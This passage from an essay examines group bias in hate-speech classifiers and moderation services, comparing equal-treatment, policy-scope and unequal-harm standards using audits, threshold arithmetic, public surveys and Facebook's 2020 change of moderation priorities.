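| "Blood type" added | 1.1 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 10% |

With these numbers, the policy's list would account for most of the gap. The average insult to Republicans would score 0.31 before the edit and 0.67 after it, crossing a threshold of 0.50. The harmless sentences provide a second check. If their scores rose just as much, the edit would have raised scores for the word "Republicans" itself instead of for insults to them.

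The edit should do little to narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, since "political affiliation" covers both, or the gap between women and men if the policy already lists gender. If those gaps remain however the policy is worded, they probably come from the model's training, and a customer cannot remove them by rewriting the list.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two policies that would make this test more precise. The permissive one removes only text that explicitly dehumanises people for a protected characteristic. The strict one removes anything disrespectful towards any person or group. "[group] are selfish" should be allowed under the first and removed under the second, whichever group fills the blank. A model that followed either policy exactly would flag the sentence at the same rate for every group, so any gap would be an error under that policy.

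Existing studies suggest that adding a short entry to the list may not be enough to close a gap. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, found that language models given only a platform's written policy often flagged acceptable posts that mentioned minority groups. They kept the policy unchanged and added detailed rules learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples, listing exceptions before violations. In the best case, this cut the false alarm rate for such posts by 24.1 percentage points. If a new entry closes only part of the gap, an auditor could try rules of this kind next.

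Wang and Song used a similar design on general language models. They gave the models HateCheck's shared templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. For one comparison, they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt and kept everything else the same. The models generated their confidence scores as part of their answers, whereas a guard model's score can come directly from the probabilities of its verdicts.

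The experiment would also require little compute. Testing one term per group with the original policy, the two additions and the permissive and strict policies needs 12,000 prompts. Llama Guard 3 took about 0.3 seconds per text in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, so the experiment would take about an hour on similar hardware.

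## Whether the same insult should get the same score

A swap test can show that a service scores "women are selfish" above "men are selfish", but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. The three main standards for judging this are equal treatment, policy scope and unequal harm.

Equal treatment means giving identical statements the same verdict, whichever group they target. Rozado takes this view in his brief on OpenAI's moderation endpoint. He calls it "a slippery slope" for AI systems to treat groups differently, and says that doing so is in most cases contrary to the values of liberal democracies. He applies this to traits such as sex and ethnicity, and also to partly chosen ones such as religion and political party.

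OpenAI's written definitions limit hate to attacks based on listed traits. By this standard, a low hate score for an insult to Republicans is not an error, because the insult belongs under harassment. Gender is a listed trait, however, so by the same standard an insult should get the same score whether it targets women or men.

Under the unequal harm standard, the same words do more damage to people who already face discrimination. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as "a discursive act of discrimination" that denies its targets equal rights and opportunities, an account similar to that of the philosopher Teresa Marques. They say it does this both constitutively and causally. For example, a shop sign that reads "No Muslims" itself excludes people (the constitutive part) and may encourage the shop next door to do the same (the causal part). On this account, "men are selfish" may be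 rude, but it does little to deny men rights or opportunities.

Hartmann and colleagues do not conclude that insults to marginalised groups should get higher scores. In their swap test, they count a higher score for a marginalised group as a bias against it. This is consistent with their definition when the sentence is harmless, like "being gay is fun", which doesn't discriminate against anyone. They consider it much harder to write hateful sentences that mean the same thing about two groups, and they left this out of their audit.

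### The standards and the January 2023 ranking

Rozado's ranking of 78 terms is a useful test of the two standards that allow unequal scores. Under equal treatment, every difference in this table would be a fault.

| Result | Does policy scope explain it? | Does unequal harm explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims scored above Republicans | yes | yes |
| Women scored above men | no | yes |
| Poor and elderly people scored below white people and Christians | yes | no |
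| Liberals scored above conservatives | no | no |
| Democrats scored above Republicans | no | no |

Insults against poor and elderly people score low because OpenAI's list of protected characteristics leaves out age and class (other than caste). The list cannot explain the gap between women and men unless OpenAI's original rule covered only women. OpenAI would then need a reason to treat them differently, and the obvious one is that the same insult harms women more than men.

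Insults against poor people scored higher than those against rich people, and insults against elderly people scored higher than those against young people. Those gaps could be defended on the grounds that the same insult harms some groups more than others. But insults against poor people also scored lower than those against men, Canadians and people of normal weight, which is hard to justify by differences in harm.

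A policy could combine the two standards by listing certain traits and, within each, giving more protection to the group that faces more discrimination. This would explain the first three rows but not the political gaps, because the policy would either leave politics out or have to treat liberals as the more disadvantaged side. The political gaps are the hardest of Rozado's results to defend, although the gap between the parties is at most small and he did not show how often it changed a flag.

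### Harm and thresholds

Scores express confidence, not harm, so an insult doesn't necessarily need a higher score when it targets one group, even if it does more harm to that group. A website can take harm into account when it sets the threshold.

Suppose that leaving a hateful comment online does harm H, wrongly removing a harmless one costs C, and the comment is hateful with probability p. Removal is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

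p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly flagging a comment does as much harm as missing a hateful one, the threshold is 0.50. If missed hate against one group does twice as much harm, the threshold for comments about that group falls to 0.33. Customers can see and change a threshold, but not an adjustment hidden in the score.

Lower thresholds can also remove harmless posts about the groups they are meant to protect. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. If it raised a harmless sentence's score to 0.49, a site with a threshold of 0.50 would keep the sentence, but a site that had lowered its threshold to 0.33 to protect gay people would remove it. The argument from unequal harm therefore works best with a classifier that doesn't already score sentences too high for naming the group.

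### When the group changes the meaning

Giving both versions of a sentence the same score is hardest to defend when swapping the group changes the meaning. Garg and colleagues call pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" asymmetric counterfactuals. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians are greedy" similarly introduces an old antisemitic stereotype. Sometimes the version about the dominant group is worse, since "white power" is a racist slogan and "black power" is not.

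It is not always obvious that two comments should get the same score when they differ only in the group they name. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) describes a comment that teases "you boys" about not going fishing on vacation. With "Hindus" in place of "boys", it can read as mockery of a religion, and people often did not insist on equal treatment for pairs like this.

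Garg and colleagues tested enforcing equal scores by training toxicity classifiers with a penalty for any change in the logit when one identity term replaced another. With the strongest penalty, the average difference between swapped versions of harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. Overall performance hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method they tried.

The new model did worse than the original on toxic comments that mentioned a group, missing 83 that the original had caught and catching only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, so a model that ignored the group had lost information it needed. That does not explain the other 56, about two thirds of the 83.

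The researchers also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap is less likely to change the meaning. The effect still spread to toxic comments, where the average difference fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to treat the identity terms almost as synonyms, so it could not distinguish them where the difference mattered. The effect barely extended to terms missing from the training list, for which even the strongest penalty only reduced the difference from 0.091 to 0.076.

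This objection has limited force against Rozado's test, because many negative adjectives mean much the same thing whichever group they describe. An auditor could remove every adjective that matches a stereotype about one of the groups and check whether the gaps remain. If "women are dishonest" still scored higher than "men are dishonest", a difference in meaning would be a weak explanation for the gap.

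### Equal scores against equal error rates

Even if swapping the group never changed an insult's meaning, equal scores would not guarantee equal protection. A website might care more about error rates on real posts, such as what share of the hateful posts about each group the service misses. Equal scores and equal error rates can conflict when people attack one group more often than another, or in different words.

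In this invented example, "[group] are at it again" is sometimes a hostile remark and sometimes a friendly joke:

| Wording | Hateful posts about A | Harmless posts about A | Hateful posts about B | Harmless posts about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| "[group] are at it again" | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Other indirect attacks | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a classifier flags only open insults and ignores which group they target. Changing group A to group B in a post never changes its score, so the classifier passes every swap test. But if people who attack B avoid open insults more often, the classifier might miss, say, 20 percent of the hateful posts about A and 60 percent of those about B.

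The provider could lower the miss rate for B to 20 percent, the same as for A, by flagging "B are at it again". But the service would then flag that sentence about B and allow the same sentence about A, so it would fail the swap test. It would also wrongly flag 40 harmless posts about B and none about A.

The example also shows how accurate scores can differ between groups. Of the 50 posts that say "A are at it again", 10 are hateful, so a score of 0.20 would be right. For B, 40 of 80 are hateful, so the right score would be 0.50. A classifier whose scores match the real probabilities, as OpenAI says it intends its scores to do, would therefore score this sentence higher for B. Someone who used it as a friendly joke about B would also get the higher score, because the sentence is more often meant as an attack when it is about B than when it is about A.

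In the HateXplain posts that Hartmann and colleagues used, the share labeled hateful ranged from 45 percent of posts with terms about disability to 97 percent of posts with terms about Muslims. These figures describe a research collection rather than ordinary traffic, but a classifier trained on similar data would learn from these differences.

Garg and colleagues observed the conflict in practice when enforcing equal scores made a model's false alarms more even across groups but its misses less even. For each pair of identity terms, they compared the shares of harmless comments that the model correctly allowed and the shares of toxic comments that it caught. Under the strongest penalty for unequal scores, the average difference fell from 0.084 to 0.041 for harmless comments but rose from 0.082 to 0.112 for toxic ones.

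A developer may be able to reduce this trade-off by combining methods. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared ways to reduce gender bias in language classifiers. Methods aimed at swapped sentences did not necessarily improve error rates by group, and the reverse was also true, but combining both kinds reduced both biases. In the invented example, a combination could not remove the conflict entirely, because the words alone don't show which posts are jokes. More context, such as earlier comments in the thread, might show which ones are.

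### How the public judges identical insults

People tend to favour equal treatment when they see both versions of a comment together. Dorner and colleagues took comments from Jigsaw's public collection and switched the group between men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people. They asked crowd workers whether a moderator should treat the two versions alike. For 240 pairs made by replacing words, workers judged different treatment unfair in 86 percent of their answers. Nine workers saw each pair, and most of them took this view in 97.5 percent of the pairs.

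In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) then showed 1,000 people 1,500 pairs on which earlier answers had varied most. Even on these pairs, answers leaned towards equal treatment. The odds of accepting different treatment were about a third lower when the comments differed by gender than when they differed by race. This counts against the idea that the public would approve of the gap between women and men in Rozado's results.

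In this survey, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their own judgments about equal treatment, but independents supported it more than Democrats did. People whose education ended with high school also supported it more than university graduates did. All the participants came from crowdsourcing platforms, so they may not represent the wider public.

The target seems to matter more when people judge only one version. Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Expression at the edge*, asked 3,065 American students to imagine a professor making a hostile statement about a group. One version claimed that the group "play the victim to get special treatment", and another that the country would be better without them. The researchers varied the group at random and asked how the university should respond. Compared with the same statements about white people, support for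 suspending or firing the professor was higher by:

- 33 percentage points for black people
- 23 points for Jewish people
- 22 points for Muslims
- 13 points for transgender people

Abramitzky and colleagues also asked directly whether rules on offensive speech should consider the target's identity. Among the students, 64 percent said yes, compared with 52 percent of American adults in a follow-up survey. Students who said the target's identity should not matter were still 22 percentage points more likely to punish the professor for a statement about black people than for one about white people.

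The differences were much smaller when people decided whether to delete a post. In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans to act as if they ran a social media platform. Participants removed 60.4 percent of hostile posts about black people, 58.6 percent of those about Jewish people, 54.8 percent of those about Palestinians and 54.6 percent of those about white people. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to remove posts about black and Jewish people than posts about white people.

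The parties disagreed more about how much to remove, with Democrats typically 10 to 20 points more willing to delete a post. Democrats also overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove them.

The studies differ too much to show that seeing both versions makes people want equal treatment. They used different sentences and samples, and firing a professor is a harsher step than deleting a comment. But if seeing both versions does have this effect, annotators who label training data one text at a time may mark an insult to black people as hate and the same insult to white people as acceptable, even if they would call that unfair if they saw both. A provider that wants equal treatment could show annotators both versions before they choose a label.

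### Severity, parties and gender

The target can make less difference to people's judgments when the language is extreme, as with classifier scores. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals". Support for deleting the post or suspending the account was 69 percent when the post attacked someone for their gender, 72 percent for sexual orientation and 74 percent for ethnicity or skin colour. The differences were larger in the United States, where support was about 48 percent for gender and 60 percent for the other two.

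The post described the victim only as having a different gender from the attacker, so the results do not show whether people would protect women more than men. Neither Solomon and colleagues nor Abramitzky and colleagues included women or men as a target group. The best public evidence on this pair therefore comes from the surveys that showed both comments together, and it favours treating the comments alike.

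For political targets, public opinion is closer to what the policies cover. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented social media posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. People considered hate against women and Muslim immigrants more problematic than hate against political partisans. The researchers used the same insults ("[group] are dumb") and threats for every group, but adapted the discriminatory and vilifying messages to each one.

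They also found that people's judgments favoured their own political camp. If annotators share this bias and more of them belong to one camp than the other, a classifier could learn to score insults to Democrats higher than the same insults to Republicans, or the reverse. None of the three standards would justify a gap that arose this way.

### Facebook's change of priorities

Facebook tried equal treatment on a large scale for years before deciding to move away from it. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, December 2020) reported on internal documents about an overhaul of the company's hate speech algorithms. Its "race-blind" practices had made it more vigilant about slurs against white users, while it deleted innocuous posts by people of colour.

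Facebook called the new project WoW, after "worst of the worst". Nieman Lab's *Facebook will spend less time policing “Men are trash” content* (2020) summarised the plan as more effort against vile content about underrepresented groups and less against comments about "whites, men, and Americans". This is close to the threshold version of unequal harm, because Facebook was changing how aggressively its software screened for certain attacks.

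Part of the case for the change came from users. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), which summarised later reporting by The Washington Post, Facebook's researchers asked thousands of users in 2019 to rank abusive posts. Even white conservatives consistently rated posts aimed at minority groups as the most harmful. Yet the detection software targeted comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group.

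The race-blind system therefore produced unequal results, like the classifier in the invented example. The reports do not explain why the software detected attacks on white people more easily. One possible reason is that people use more indirect language when they attack minorities.

The researchers recommended retuning the software to find and delete hate against black, Jewish and LGBTQ people, among others. Facebook rejected the recommendations, and Axios quotes a reference to "conservative partners" in connection with the decision. Both accounts can be true if Facebook reduced its effort against milder attacks on white people and men but rejected the stronger measures to protect minorities.

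The Press Herald reports that the documents largely confirmed civil rights groups' complaints about which hate speech stayed online, but that Facebook did not disclose its findings to civil rights leaders, who could have challenged its choice.
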